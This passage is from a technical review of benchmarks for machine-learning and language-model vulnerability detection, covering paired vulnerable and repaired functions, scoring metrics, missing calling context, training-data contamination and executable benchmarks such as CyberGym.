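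The C and C++ column supports this. PrimeVul's score rises from 55% to 74% and DiverseVul's from 65% to 76%, close to TitanVul's 78%. Big-Vul's stays at 52%, so the choice of weaknesses can't be its only problem. But most of these C and C++ samples are probably generated, because the real samples include so few of the weaknesses typical of those languages.

BenchVul is also less independent of the training data than a newly collected test set such as VentiVul. Its real functions come from the same seven datasets as the training data, so the same projects can appear in both even after deduplication.

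### Generated samples that helped on real code

Li and colleagues found a case where artificial training data helped, although the results for Juliet and SARD suggest that such data is of little use on real software. They used the same process that had filled the gaps in BenchVul, with language models in four roles. One invents an application and a way to attack it, another writes code with the flaw, a third repairs the code, and a fourth checks that the flaw was present and is now gone. They added 100 new pairs per weakness to TitanVul, none of which duplicated samples in BenchVul.

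Accuracy rose from 88.1% to 93.2% on the real part of BenchVul and from 78.5% to 88.8% on the generated part. The second gain is weaker evidence because the same process produced both the new training samples and the generated test samples, so the model could have become better at recognising that process's style.

The gain on real code is harder to dismiss and probably genuine, but its size is uncertain. It amounts to only about 19 of 380 functions. Li and colleagues averaged three runs for each training set, and the runs without the extra data had a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points.

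The reported gains were especially large for rare weaknesses. For passwords and keys written into the code, accuracy rose from 59% to 86%. But BenchVul has no real examples of that weakness, so the experiment can't show whether the model would find more of them in real software.

Unlike Juliet's samples, these generated samples cover varied applications and programming languages, and they add to a much larger collection of real flaws instead of replacing it. Both differences could matter. Li and colleagues did not compare the generated samples with an equal number of extra real ones, or add them to a poor dataset such as Big-Vul. Their result therefore supports supplementing real training data with generated code, but not replacing it.

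### Causes that are hard to separate

Researchers can test the effect of exact duplicates by deleting them, and can calculate the effect of a lower share of vulnerable code if they know how often a detector flags safe code. Neither effect explains why LineVul trained on Juliet does no better on Devign than flagging every function, because Lu and Lagaisse had removed duplicates and the two datasets have fairly similar shares of vulnerable functions.

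The effect of label errors is harder to measure. Real-Vul reuses Big-Vul's labels, errors included, so it can't show how much those errors matter. The earlier version of Li and colleagues' paper has a more useful comparison. UniXcoder reached 65% on BenchVul after training on all the public datasets combined, with duplicates removed, and 77% after training on TitanVul, a smaller, filtered selection from the same sources. But the filter probably also changed the mix of projects and weaknesses, so better labels may not explain all of the improvement.

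The effect of project style is even harder to separate from other causes. Juliet, Devign and Big-Vul differ in their projects, weaknesses, labelling rules and size, and Lu and Lagaisse acknowledge that their experiments can't isolate the effect of any one of these differences. LineVul's opposite results on Chromium and Linux suggest that project style matters, but the two projects also have different kinds of flaw. A cleaner test would keep the labelling rules and weaknesses the same and change only the project.

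The choice of safe examples can matter as much as any of these. Li and colleagues trained their five models on balanced versions of ReVeal and Real-Vul. Accuracy on held-out data from the same dataset was 75–80% for ReVeal and 96–97% for Real-Vul, but every model scored about 50% on the real part of BenchVul. The safe examples in ReVeal and Real-Vul are mostly unrelated functions from the same projects, whereas every safe function in BenchVul is the repaired version of a vulnerable one. Li and colleagues concluded that the models had learned to recognise code that resembles vulnerable code, but could not tell whether someone had fixed it.

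## Vulnerable code paired with its repaired version

If a dataset's safe functions come from different projects than its vulnerable ones, or are usually shorter, a detector can score well by learning those differences. Pairing each vulnerable function with its repaired version removes most of them, because the two come from the same project, have the same style and usually differ by a few lines. A detector that relies only on features the two versions share will give both the same answer and get one of them wrong.

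Researchers had used pairs to show that detectors often miss a repair well before Li and colleagues built BenchVul.

### Detectors that missed the repair

In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2024) tested six trained classifiers, five of them from a public ranking of detectors on Devign. The best was 69% accurate on that dataset.

They first altered the test functions in ways that leave a program's meaning intact, such as renaming a function, reordering its parameters or adding a comment. A detector that relied on what the code does would give the same answer as before. On average, accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points. Calling every function safe would give about 54% on Devign and the six detectors averaged 66%, so they lost about a fifth of their lead over that baseline. Renaming did little harm, while adding a call to an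 extra function that has no effect lowered one detector's accuracy by 18 points.

Training on altered code helped only when the test code was altered in the same way. The detectors then regained about 69% of the accuracy they had lost. When the test code was altered differently, accuracy fell by 3.2 points, a larger drop than with no altered code in training.

*Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) reports a much larger effect on Devign, where such changes altered the predictions of VulBERTa and PLBART in 49% of cases. In Risse and Böhme's earlier tests, the same two detectors each lost only about 2 points of accuracy. The two studies used different alterations, and some of the changed predictions correct earlier errors. Even so, flipping half the predictions would normally bring accuracy close to 50%, so the 49% figure warrants some caution.

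For their second test, Risse and Böhme looked up the repaired version of each vulnerable function in Devign. They called the resulting dataset VulnPatchPairs. The six detectors' accuracies were:

| Trained on | Tested on Devign | Tested on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Devign | 63–69% | 29–53% |
| Pairs | 55–58% | 57–62% |

A detector that gives both halves of every pair the same answer has an accuracy of exactly 50%. CodeBERT scored only 29%, so it must have flagged the repaired half and cleared the flawed one in at least 41% of pairs. It had probably learned a misleading cue. The cue could be function length, because fixes usually add code, and a detector that associates longer functions with flaws would tend to flag the repaired half.

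Wrong labels can't explain these results. Risse and Böhme checked 100 of Devign's vulnerable labels and confirmed 68. If the other 32 pairs contain no flaw, a perfect detector would mark both versions safe and be scored correct on one of them, so its overall accuracy would be about 84%.

### How PrimeVul is built

VulnPatchPairs covers only two projects. Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul to be broader and cleaner, in four steps:

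1. They merged the fix commits and changed functions from Big-Vul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul, and left out Devign because many of its commits don't fix a vulnerability.
2. They removed duplicates, ignoring spaces and line breaks. In the older datasets, up to 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions had an exact copy in the training data.
3. They kept only the vulnerable functions that passed one of their two stricter labelling rules. The safe functions are the repaired versions and the functions that the same commits left unchanged.
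4. They sorted everything by date. The oldest 80% is for training, the next 10% for tuning and the latest 10% for testing, with all samples from one commit in the same part.

The dataset covers 755 projects and 140 CWE categories. A subset of 5,480 pairs includes only vulnerable functions that share at least 80% of their text with the repaired version, so it omits functions that the fix deleted or largely rewrote.

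PrimeVul has a separate score for each of two questions. The first is how useful a detector would be in practice. For this, Ding and colleagues adjust the detector until it flags at most 0.5% of safe functions, then measure the share of vulnerabilities it misses. The second is whether the detector can tell a flaw from its repair. Each pair has one of four outcomes:

- Correct: the detector flags the vulnerable half and clears the repaired one.
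- Both flagged: it calls both halves vulnerable.
- Both cleared: it calls both halves safe.
- Reversed: it clears the vulnerable half and flags the repaired one.

### The arithmetic of pairs

Some simple detectors show how this scoring differs from the usual measures:

| Detector | Accuracy | Recall | F1 | Pairs correct | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 50% | 100% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
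| Clears everything | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Flips a coin for each function | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Flags 90% of functions at random | 50% | 90% | 64% | 9% | 9% |
| Flags every vulnerable function and 80% of repaired ones | 60% | 100% | 71% | 20% | 0% |

If a detector flags each function with probability p, whatever the code, then:

- both flagged = p²
- both cleared = (1 − p)²
- correct = reversed = p × (1 − p), which is never more than 25%
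- F1 = 2p / (1 + 2p), which rises with p

F1 therefore rewards a detector for flagging more, even at random. The share of correct pairs doesn't, but it can understate what a detector has learned. The detector in the last row of the table has learned something, because it never flags only the repaired version, yet it gets fewer pairs correct than coin flips would.

Subtracting the percentage of reversed pairs from the percentage of correct ones fixes this. The difference, or net score, is 0 for every detector that guesses and 20 points for the one in the last row. *AEGIS* (2026), which presents a detection system, is one of the papers that report it. Accuracy on a paired dataset gives the same information. A correct pair has two right answers, a reversed pair has none, and any other pair has one, so accuracy is 50% plus half the net score.

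### Results from 2024

StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, had an F1 of 68.26% on Big-Vul after training on it. The same model scored 3.09% on PrimeVul, less than the roughly 5% it would have got by flagging every function as vulnerable. Vulnerable functions are rarer in PrimeVul (about 3%, compared with about 4.5% in Big-Vul), but that difference is far too small to explain most of the fall. When Ding and colleagues trained StarCoder2 on PrimeVul instead, its F1 there was 18.05%. Its accuracy was 96–97% in all three tests.

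After that training, StarCoder2 missed about 90% of the vulnerabilities when it could flag no more than 0.5% of safe functions. The test data had 695 vulnerable and 25,216 safe functions, so it would find about 72 of the vulnerable ones, miss about 623, and raise up to 126 false alarms. More than a third of its reports would be real.

The paired test gave these results, with the net score added:

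| Detector | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2, trained on PrimeVul | 2.3% | 8.2% | 88.3% | 1.2% | 1.1 |
| GPT-3.5, reasoning step by step | 6.2% | 4.8% | 83.5% | 5.5% | 0.7 |
| GPT-4, given two examples | 5.1% | 71.6% | 21.5% | 1.8% | 3.4 |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 12.9% | 54.3% | 24.5% | 8.3% | 4.6 |
| Random guessing | 22.7% | 26.2% | 26.4% | 24.7% | −2.0 |

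GPT-4 was slightly better than chance at telling vulnerable code from its repaired version, although Ding and colleagues concluded that even GPT-4 could not outperform random guessing. It did not get more pairs right than random guessing did, but it got more pairs right than it reversed, while random guessing reversed more than it got right. GPT-4's main failing was that it gave both versions the same answer in 79% of pairs.

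Pairing alone doesn't make a test hard. On pairs from Big-Vul, the five models that Ding and colleagues trained on that dataset labelled both halves correctly 23–41% of the time and swapped the labels only 1–4% of the time. The best result is well above the 25% of Big-Vul's vulnerable labels that Chen and colleagues judged right in a small audit. The models probably told the halves of some pairs apart by something other than the flaw, and the copies in Big-Vul's training data are one possible explanation.

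### Results for models of 2025 and 2026

*A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) tested 68 models with the same instructions. The researchers ran seven of the models on six sets of C and C++ pairs, including PrimeVul and VulnPatchPairs. Every model judged each function three times, and the majority answer counted. The table shows results on the largest set, which the researchers assembled themselves. All but one of these results come from a sample of 1,000 pairs. In half of those pairs, someone had reproduced the flaw by running the code.

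| Model | Correct | Both flagged | Reversed | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 3.7% | 21.7 | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 1.9% | 15.8 | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 11.2% | 9.5 | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 1.9% | 9.2 | 67.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash* | 8.4% | 82.3% | 1.0% | 7.4 | 68.3% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 3.4% | 6.8 | 52.4% |

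*On all 5,705 pairs in the set.

GPT-5.2 had the highest or joint highest F1 of the seven models on five of the six sets, mainly because it flagged so much. Choosing a model by F1 would mostly mean choosing the one that flags the most code. Across all 42 combinations of model and set, F1 had a correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both the vulnerable and repaired versions, and only 0.16 with the share it got correct.

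The small Qwen3-8B got more pairs correct than Claude Opus 4.8 on four of the six sets, but it also reversed far more pairs. The net scores of 37 of the 68 models were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Seven models with extra security training were among the weaker ones, with net scores between −3 and 4.

The seven models got 7–18% of PrimeVul's pairs correct, and GPT-4 got 13% in 2024, so the test reflects little of the progress made in the two years since. It also can't rank models reliably, because a difference of three percentage points on 200 pairs is within sampling error.

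Two details of the test set-up had mostly small effects on scores. Having a language model read the verdict from each answer, instead of a script that looks for a fixed line, changed the typical score by 0.1 points. With one such judge, however, GPT-5.2's share of correct pairs fell from 11.1% to 6.4%. Under PrimeVul's own limit of 1,024 tokens per answer, 19% of GPT-5.2's answers had no verdict. On the 90 pairs tested at both limits, raising the limit to 32,768 tokens added about two points, which could be chance.

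Cichoń and Dmitruk also trained a simple classifier on the numbers an open model computes internally while it reads a function. When the two versions in a pair were nearly equal in length, this classifier typically picked out the vulnerable one 78% of the time, compared with 64% for a classifier that used only word frequencies. The written answers of the six models they examined this way scored no higher than 57% on the full sample, so the answers left out information that the models' internal state contained. But the classifier typically scored only 55% where the fix had removed code, because it had mainly learned to recognise the kind of code that fixes add.

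Pairing doesn't remove every clue. The repaired version is longer in 87.5% of these pairs, so anyone who sees both versions can usually identify the vulnerable one by choosing the shorter. Pairing prevents this only if the detector is given one function at a time.

### Giving the detector more to work with

Some systems look up descriptions of known vulnerabilities or similar code before the model answers, a method called retrieval. In *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (September 2026), Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues found that only six of 31 studies using retrieval for this purpose provided everything needed to run the system again. They compared five of these systems on PrimeVul's pairs, using 22 open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters.

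Vul-RAG did best, with 22% of pairs correct. It has the model check whether the code contains the cause of a known flaw without the matching fix. VulTriage reached 21%, below the 34% its developers had reported with GPT-4o. With Llama-3.1-8B, GRACE had an F1 of 67% but got almost no pairs correct, which is what flagging all the code as vulnerable would produce.

Kaniewski and colleagues also tested models after filling Vul-RAG's knowledge base with notes on the test pairs themselves, including the cause of each flaw and its fix. The models then averaged 51%, and the best reached 73%. The model used for Vul-RAG's 22% result scored 66% with these notes, though the two figures may not cover the same pairs. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be knowing what to look for. The weaker models often failed even with the answer available, and the study included none of the largest models.

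The highest result on PrimeVul's pairs is 64%, from a multi-agent system that first describes how the code should behave. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite it as the only score far above the rest.

Paired tests have also moved beyond single functions. *DREA* (2026) uses 100 pairs to test agents that can explore a whole repository, and sorts the results into PrimeVul's four outcomes. A language model also grades the reasoning behind each correctly flagged flaw, because an agent can flag the right version for the wrong reason.

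*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, May 2026) shows how much the choice of safe examples matters. It tested six leading models on 150 functions, about half of them vulnerable, which it describes as a balanced sample, not as matched pairs. Accuracy ranged from 71% to 83%, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 78%. Opus 4.8's net score on the 1,000 pairs implies an accuracy of only 58%. Matching is unlikely to be the only reason for the gap, because the tests also differ in language, instructions and kinds of flaw.

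The six models flagged 15–46% of the safe functions, and even the lowest rate would be a problem in practice. OpenAI's Codex 5.3 found 82% of the flaws and flagged 15% of the safe functions. If one function in 34 were vulnerable, about one in seven of its reports would be real. Dahiya and colleagues ranked their own company's model first, with a false-positive rate of 10%. Its lead over Codex 5.3 is four functions out of 72.

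### Functions that nobody can judge alone

All these tests on single functions assume that a function's code is enough to tell whether it is vulnerable. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) tested this assumption in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*. Of 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection from leading conferences and journals, 88% defined the task as judging a function by itself.

Two security researchers on the team spent more than 150 hours reviewing 300 functions labelled vulnerable, 100 each from Big-Vul, Devign and DiverseVul. They rejected the wrong labels and judged that, in all 151 remaining functions, a reader could not accurately identify the vulnerability from the function alone. Most of these vulnerabilities depended on what callers pass to the function or on what the functions it calls do.

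The researchers also took 90 functions labelled safe and tried to imagine surrounding code that would make each one vulnerable. They succeeded with 82.

This standard is strict, because a reviewer who sees a missing length check can reasonably suspect a flaw without proof that a caller ever sends too much data. Li and colleagues accepted flaws that a reader could recognise from the function, and found 190 real pairs for BenchVul. The result of none in 151 therefore rules out certainty, but reviewers may still be able to make a good guess.

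One of the 151 functions could have been like the first half of this made-up pair, which is based on a real division-by-zero flaw in DiverseVul:

```c
/* before the fix */
int slice_size(int input_size, int num_splits)
{
    return input_size / num_splits;
}

/* after the fix */
int slice_size(int input_size, int num_splits)
{
    if (num_splits == 0)
        return -1;
    return input_size / num_splits;
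}
```

The first version is dangerous only if some caller can pass zero, and the second is safe only if every caller checks for −1 before using the result as a size. Whether either function is vulnerable therefore depends on its callers. The benchmark would give no credit to a reviewer who flagged both versions out of caution or cleared both out of trust, even if that reviewer understood the code perfectly. A reviewer who saw the two versions together could easily say which is safer, but the benchmarks don't test this.

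If the functions contain too little information, high scores on the older datasets need another explanation. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier that used only how often each word appears in a function, ignoring word order. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop.

| Dataset | Best published F1 | Word counts only | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 96% | 86% | 9% |
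| Devign | 68% | 62% | 65% |
| DiverseVul | 48% | 11% | 10% |

The last column follows from the share of vulnerable functions in each dataset. On Big-Vul, a classifier that can't tell what the code does comes within ten points of the best published score. On Devign, flagging every function gives about as good an F1 score as the detectors get, so accuracy is more informative. Word counts gave 63% accuracy there, compared with 68% for the best published detector and about 52% for calling every function safe. On DiverseVul, word counts were nearly useless. The experiment shows that a detector could score well on Big-Vul by relying on word counts, though it doesn't prove that the published ones did.

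### What pairs distort

Pairs make such shortcuts much harder to use, but they introduce other distortions. The label "safe" on the repaired half means only that developers fixed one flaw. The function may contain another, or the fix may be incomplete, and a detector that flags either problem is marked wrong on the pair. Triggering a flaw proves that it exists, but no equivalent test proves that a function has none. Running the software before and after the fix can confirm only that the known flaw is gone.

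The label also depends entirely on a small edit. If that edit had nothing to do with security, the pair has no correct answer, and even a perfect detector fails it. Ding and colleagues' own audit found that 86–92% of PrimeVul's vulnerable labels are right, so a perfect detector would get only about that share of pairs correct. They accepted 36% of the labels in VulnPatchPairs, so the limit there would be about 36%. The requirement that the two halves of a pair share 80% of their text also favours small, local fixes.

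Precision measured on pairs is a poor guide to precision in use. Half the functions are vulnerable, a far larger share than in ordinary code, and this inflates precision. But the safe functions are all repaired versions of vulnerable ones, so they are especially hard to recognize as safe, which lowers it. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 55% of the repaired functions in the 1,000 pairs, but it would probably flag a much smaller share of a project's ordinary code.

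Finally, a maintainer wants to know where the flaws are in a large program, and nobody who reviews code gets it as matched pairs of vulnerable and repaired versions. The closest everyday task is checking whether a fix works, but then the reviewer can see both versions and usually knows what the flaw was.

One reply to this last objection is that a paired test measures understanding, and other scores can measure usefulness. PrimeVul has a separate score for deployment, and Ding and colleagues use pairs to test whether a model understands what makes code unsafe or relies on surface patterns in the text. They also say developers care about this ability in practice. That is reasonable, since a detector that can't distinguish repaired code from vulnerable code will keep reporting a function after the maintainers have fixed it.

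This is a good defence of the test, but a high score is easier to interpret than a low one. If the labels are accurate and the model has not seen the fixes before, one that gets most pairs correct has almost certainly understood something about the flaws. A model that gets few correct may have understood nothing, or it may not have been shown the code that calls the function. Ding and colleagues accept this too, writing that judging a function by itself "may be asking an impossible question", and they recorded each commit so that others can restore the surrounding code.

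A low score can be a poor measure of a model's ability. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 8% of pairs correct, but Lbath and colleagues report that it fixed 80% of the vulnerabilities in a benchmark of real CVEs, about as many as GPT-5.5. Although repairing a flaw is a different task from detecting one, a model that repairs flaws so often must be able to recognise what a repair changes.

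## Public vulnerabilities that a model has already read about

A paired test measures understanding only if the model hasn't already seen the fix. Researchers who train their own classifier can ensure this by testing it on data they held back from training. They can't do this with a large language model, because its developer has already trained it on much of the public web, usually without disclosing exactly which parts. CVE descriptions, fix commits, test suites such as Juliet and security researchers' write-ups are all on the web. Training data that includes a benchmark's material is said to be contaminated, and the model may then get answers right by remembering them.

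### What a model could remember

The cookie flaw in curl has a public advisory, a fix commit, two OSV records and an announcement. A model that had learned from these could have an advantage in several ways:

- It could recall the flaw. If it remembers that curl's path comparison read past a one-byte block, it can report this without analysing the code.
- It could recall the fix. In a paired test, it could then clear the repaired function because the text looks familiar.
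- It could know the project. If it has learned how curl stores cookies and what its functions expect from their callers, it needs less context to judge any piece of curl code.

Knowing curl would also help a model find undiscovered flaws. Remembering an old flaw or its fix is much less useful because the maintainers have already repaired the flaw, though the memory could help someone find the same mistake in an outdated copy.

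*Benchmark Contamination* (2026), a classification of these problems, distinguishes training on the benchmark from training on its source material. Keeping a benchmark off the web achieves little if the vulnerabilities in it are already public. For example, *Chasing Shadows* (2025) reports no PrimeVul-related content in Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. But PrimeVul's functions come from public repositories, so a model could have learned them there.

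*LessLeak-Bench* (2025) reports no leaked samples among 35 from Vul4J and 15 from VJBench, two sets of Java vulnerabilities. Researchers can rarely run such a check on the leading models because their training data is secret.

In a 2023 study by Asare, Nagappan and Asokan, cited in a survey by Nong and colleagues, GitHub's coding assistant Copilot reproduced the original vulnerable code about 33% of the time, and more often for older vulnerabilities. That pattern fits memorisation, since older code has had longer to spread across the web. But the study tested Copilot on writing code rather than finding flaws, and Copilot may sometimes have made a common mistake without having seen that example.

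### Open-source code and a commercial system

In *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?*, a case study from the ASE 2025 software engineering conference, Dozono, Engesser and colleagues tested five language models on code the models could not have seen. The code came from Teamscale, a commercial code-analysis tool with over 1.7 million lines of code. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes it. The team compared 35 past vulnerabilities in Teamscale with 100 CVEs in open-source Java projects.

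Each model received all the files that a fix had changed and had to name the methods that needed repair, though one correct method was enough. Any reported vulnerability that didn't overlap with the fix counted as false.

| Model | Precision, open source | Precision, Teamscale | Recall, open source | Recall, Teamscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46% | 22% | 75% | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39% | 26% | 74% | 57% |
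| GPT-4o | 67% | 45% | 76% | 57% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65% | 43% | 42% | 26% |
| o3-mini | 62% | 36% | 68% | 46% |
| Average | 56% | 34% | 67% | 45% |

Every model did worse on Teamscale, and the drop in precision was statistically significant for all but Gemini 1.5 Pro. Dozono and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that contamination raises scores. But the two sets also differ in other ways. All 35 commercial samples come from one program with a fairly uniform coding style, and the researchers acknowledge that its flaws may be unusually complex.

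The kinds of flaw also differ. Access-control flaws make up 71% of the Teamscale samples and 46% of the open-source ones. In the open-source set, these are all path traversal, in which an attacker uses a file path to reach files outside the intended folder. A reader can often see that mistake in a few lines of code. The Teamscale category is broader and may include missing permission checks, which a model can recognise only if it knows who should have access.

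GPT-4o's results are hard to explain by memory alone. On access-control flaws, its F1 score was 80% for open source and 45% for Teamscale. But on injection flaws, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a command or web page, it scored slightly higher on Teamscale, with 67% compared to 63%. Teamscale had only ten injection flaws, so that difference could be chance.

The study is good evidence that scores on public Java flaws didn't carry over to this commercial program, but it can't show how much of the 22-point gap in precision comes from memorization.

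### Flaws disclosed after training

If a test uses flaws in public projects that were disclosed after a model's training cutoff (the date its training data ends), the model should have no memory of the flaws or their fixes but should still know about the projects.

Dozono and colleagues tried this too by comparing 81 open-source CVEs from before 2023 with 19 from 2023 onward. Average F1 fell from about 61% to 48%, but only GPT-4o and o3-mini had any statistically significant declines. The test is weak because most of the newer flaws were probably public before the models' training ended. Only one of the 19 dates from 2024, and the five models' training cutoffs range from October 2023 to October 2024.

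Nong, Yi and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Assessing and Improving Prompting Large Language Models for Software Vulnerability Analysis*. They tested ten models from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4o and Llama 2, on four existing datasets of C and C++ code and on a fifth containing only vulnerabilities made public after all ten models' training cutoffs. Some models did much worse on the new flaws, which the researchers took as a sign of possible contamination. Depending on the model and task, 17–69% of correct answers rested on incorrect reasoning. A model could reach such an answer by remembering the label, but on a yes-or-no question it could also guess.

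Other studies found little or no advantage on older flaws. *JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026) split a test set for each model by whether a CVE was disclosed before or after that model's cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's F1 was 44% on the whole sample and 48% on the flaws disclosed after its cutoff. GPT-4o's was 49% and 53%. The researchers write that all four of the strongest models scored higher on the later flaws, but their results show a slight fall for DeepSeek-v3, from 30% to 29%. They suggest that the older flaws were harder. With 200 samples in total, the differences could also be due to chance.

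*Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) compared how well models detect Linux kernel flaws from before 2025 with how well they detect later ones, and found no measurable advantage from contamination. However, the best detection score was 52.1%, where guessing would give 50%, so the models had little advantage on the older flaws that they could lose on the newer ones.

Some of the test CVEs also appeared in the datasets used for extra training. In 84% of these cases, though, the training data contained nothing useful for a model to memorise, for example because the vulnerable function was missing. Counting shared CVE numbers can therefore greatly overstate contamination.

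*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports no significant difference in how often models reasoned incorrectly about CVEs from before and after their training date. Old models may have relied on memory in some tests, but models do not generally score higher on older flaws.

Some researchers have instead looked for signs of leakage in a model's behaviour. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) reports that a manual check of session logs found no explicit use of CVE records or patches. But a model can recognise a flaw without mentioning where it learned about it, and the researchers accept that contamination remains possible. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) used flaws disclosed in September and October 2025, but its researchers could only assume that the models' cutoffs were earlier that year. They reported no sign of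 leakage on the grounds that every model missed one of the flaws, which is very weak evidence that the models hadn't read about the flaws they did find.

### The same code under different names

Rewording code without changing what it does, as Risse and Böhme did, can also test for memorisation, because a model that has memorised the original may fail on the new version. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (*Learned or Memorized?*, 2026) applied this test to eight open code models and six vulnerability datasets. They renamed variables in each sample in five steps, changing more of them at each step, and recorded the largest drop in performance between consecutive steps, on a scale from 0 to 1.

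The drop was below 0.1 for CVEfixes and mostly between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other five datasets, which include Devign, DiverseVul and VulnPatchPairs. Djiré and colleagues conclude that the models may have learned general patterns from CVEfixes instead of memorising it. This would be surprising, because all six datasets contain old flaws from well-known public projects, and there is no obvious reason for models to have memorised the others but not CVEfixes.

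The size of the drop has other possible explanations, some of which the researchers give. A large drop can mean that a model never understood the code well and relied on helpful names. A small drop can mean that the model saw so many copies of a sample that it still recognises an altered version. A model that gives the same answer to every question would show no drop. The test is therefore better at measuring how fragile an answer is than at identifying the cause.

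### What the safeguards cost

Benchmark builders have several ways to limit contamination, and they differ in whether they also remove knowledge of the project:

| Safeguard | Memory of the flaw and fix | Knowledge of the project | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only flaws disclosed after the cutoff | Mostly removed | Kept | Few samples, and later models may have seen them |
| Use unpublished industrial code | Removed | Removed | Outsiders can't check the code while it stays private |
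| Alter public code | Weakened | Weakened | The code may become harder to understand |
| Audit each model separately | Identified so that users can exclude it | Kept | Models are scored on different samples |
| Move a known flaw to another program | Weakened | Depends on the new program | The flaw may not fit naturally |

Splitting by date requires only reliable dates, but the test set quickly becomes outdated as models' training cutoffs move later. JavaVulBench's date-based test set starts in July 2023, and 59% of its samples come from before Claude Sonnet 4's cutoff of March 2025. Only three of the 300 tasks in *CheckerBench* (2026), a newer benchmark, come from CVEs published after the release of Claude Opus 4.8. A disclosure date can also be later than the fix, as when curl fixes minor flaws without announcing them, so a model could have learned the repaired code before the CVE existed.

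According to the survey by Nong and colleagues, SecCodeBench-V2 avoids these problems by using 98 scenarios from private industrial code, with identifying details removed. No model could have learned them from public sources. But later models may train on such a benchmark if its builders publish it, and nobody else can check the labels if they don't.

SecRepoBench has 318 tasks in which an agent completes code in a real repository. It alters the code without changing what the code does. This method works with public projects of any age, but changing names can remove information, because developers choose names to explain their code. A model may therefore score lower on altered code because it lacks that information, as well as because it can't rely on its memory of the original.

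JavaVulBench's audit leaves users to exclude the samples a model may have seen. This keeps the full dataset available but makes models harder to compare. After the audit, 10,623 samples are usable for GPT-4o and 4,945 for Claude Sonnet 4, so a difference between their scores may come from the difference in samples. Moving a flaw to a different program would allow every model to be tested on the same samples, but someone has to check that the flaw still works there. Hazimeh and colleagues found this difficult even when they moved old bugs into newer versions of the same program.

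Most dataset builders use none of these methods. Nong and colleagues found that 49 of the 90 datasets to which leakage applies don't address it. Leakage here includes ordinary overlap between training and test data as well as contamination. Another five datasets use a random split without removing duplicates, so 54 have no effective safeguard. Only five control for contamination. Nong and colleagues blame habit more than the effort involved, since splitting existing samples by date or project requires no new labels.

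### When familiarity is a real advantage

Many practitioners look for flaws in the code that models know best. If a model has learned a lot about curl, that knowledge helps curl's maintainers each time they look for a new flaw. A benchmark that prevents the model from using it would underestimate how useful the model is to them. A company with a large private codebase doesn't have this advantage, so a test on unpublished code is more realistic for its security team.

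This is a good argument against treating all familiarity as cheating, but it doesn't justify scoring models on published flaws. A maintainer gains almost nothing from a model that remembers a flaw the project fixed three years ago. The fairest test for public software is therefore a new flaw in a familiar project, and splitting flaws by date comes closest to this. None of the studies here compares new flaws in famous projects with similar ones in obscure projects, which would show how much knowing the project helps.

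*CheckerBench* has the most direct evidence on whether models remember specific flaws. An agent gets a description of a vulnerability and has to write a checker, a rule that lets a static analyser detect it. The benchmark then runs the checker on the vulnerable and repaired code. For 100 tasks, the paper compares two rewordings of the description, one that keeps the code's original names and one that replaces them.

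Claude Opus 4.8 could identify the exact CVE in 10% of tasks with the original names and 1% with the names replaced, but its success rate fell by only three percentage points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's identification rate fell from 8% to 1%, and its success rate fell by two points. Replacing the names also hides clues to the project, so memory of the flaw and knowledge of the project together seem to have added little to the models' success. With 100 tasks, though, the true effect could be zero or several points larger than measured.

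The result may not apply to simpler tests, such as yes-or-no questions. A model that recognises a CVE can answer those from memory, but here it still has to write a working checker. *MPC-Patch-Bench* (2026) is a set of repair tasks for software that lets several parties compute on private data together. The paper argues similarly that a remembered patch must still fit the exact version of the code. The best model solved only 22.9% of the tasks, which the paper considers too low for recall to be the main explanation. That score does suggest that the model hadn't memorised most of the patches, but it could still have recalled some of those it got right.

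## Benchmarks that run the software

A score based on labels can't distinguish understanding from memory or guessing. Executable benchmarks require something a computer can run, usually an input that triggers the flaw or a patch that repairs it. CyberSecEval 2 did this with small generated programs, and newer benchmarks use real software.

The scorer must detect when an input has triggered a flaw. For C and C++, it usually does this with a sanitizer, a tool such as AddressSanitizer that turns memory errors into crashes.

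### How CyberGym builds and scores a task

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym*, turned 1,507 old vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects into tasks for agents. All of them came from Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which keeps the input that triggered each flaw and retests it as the project changes. The team built the tasks in four steps:

1. They looked up the day on which the saved input stopped crashing the program, since developers must have committed the fix shortly before.
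2. They searched that day's commits for the first one without the crash. This gave them the fix, the old code and the repaired code.
3. GPT-4.1 rewrote the commit message as a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long.
4. They reran the saved input on both versions and dropped duplicates, commits that fixed several things and commits with uninformative messages.

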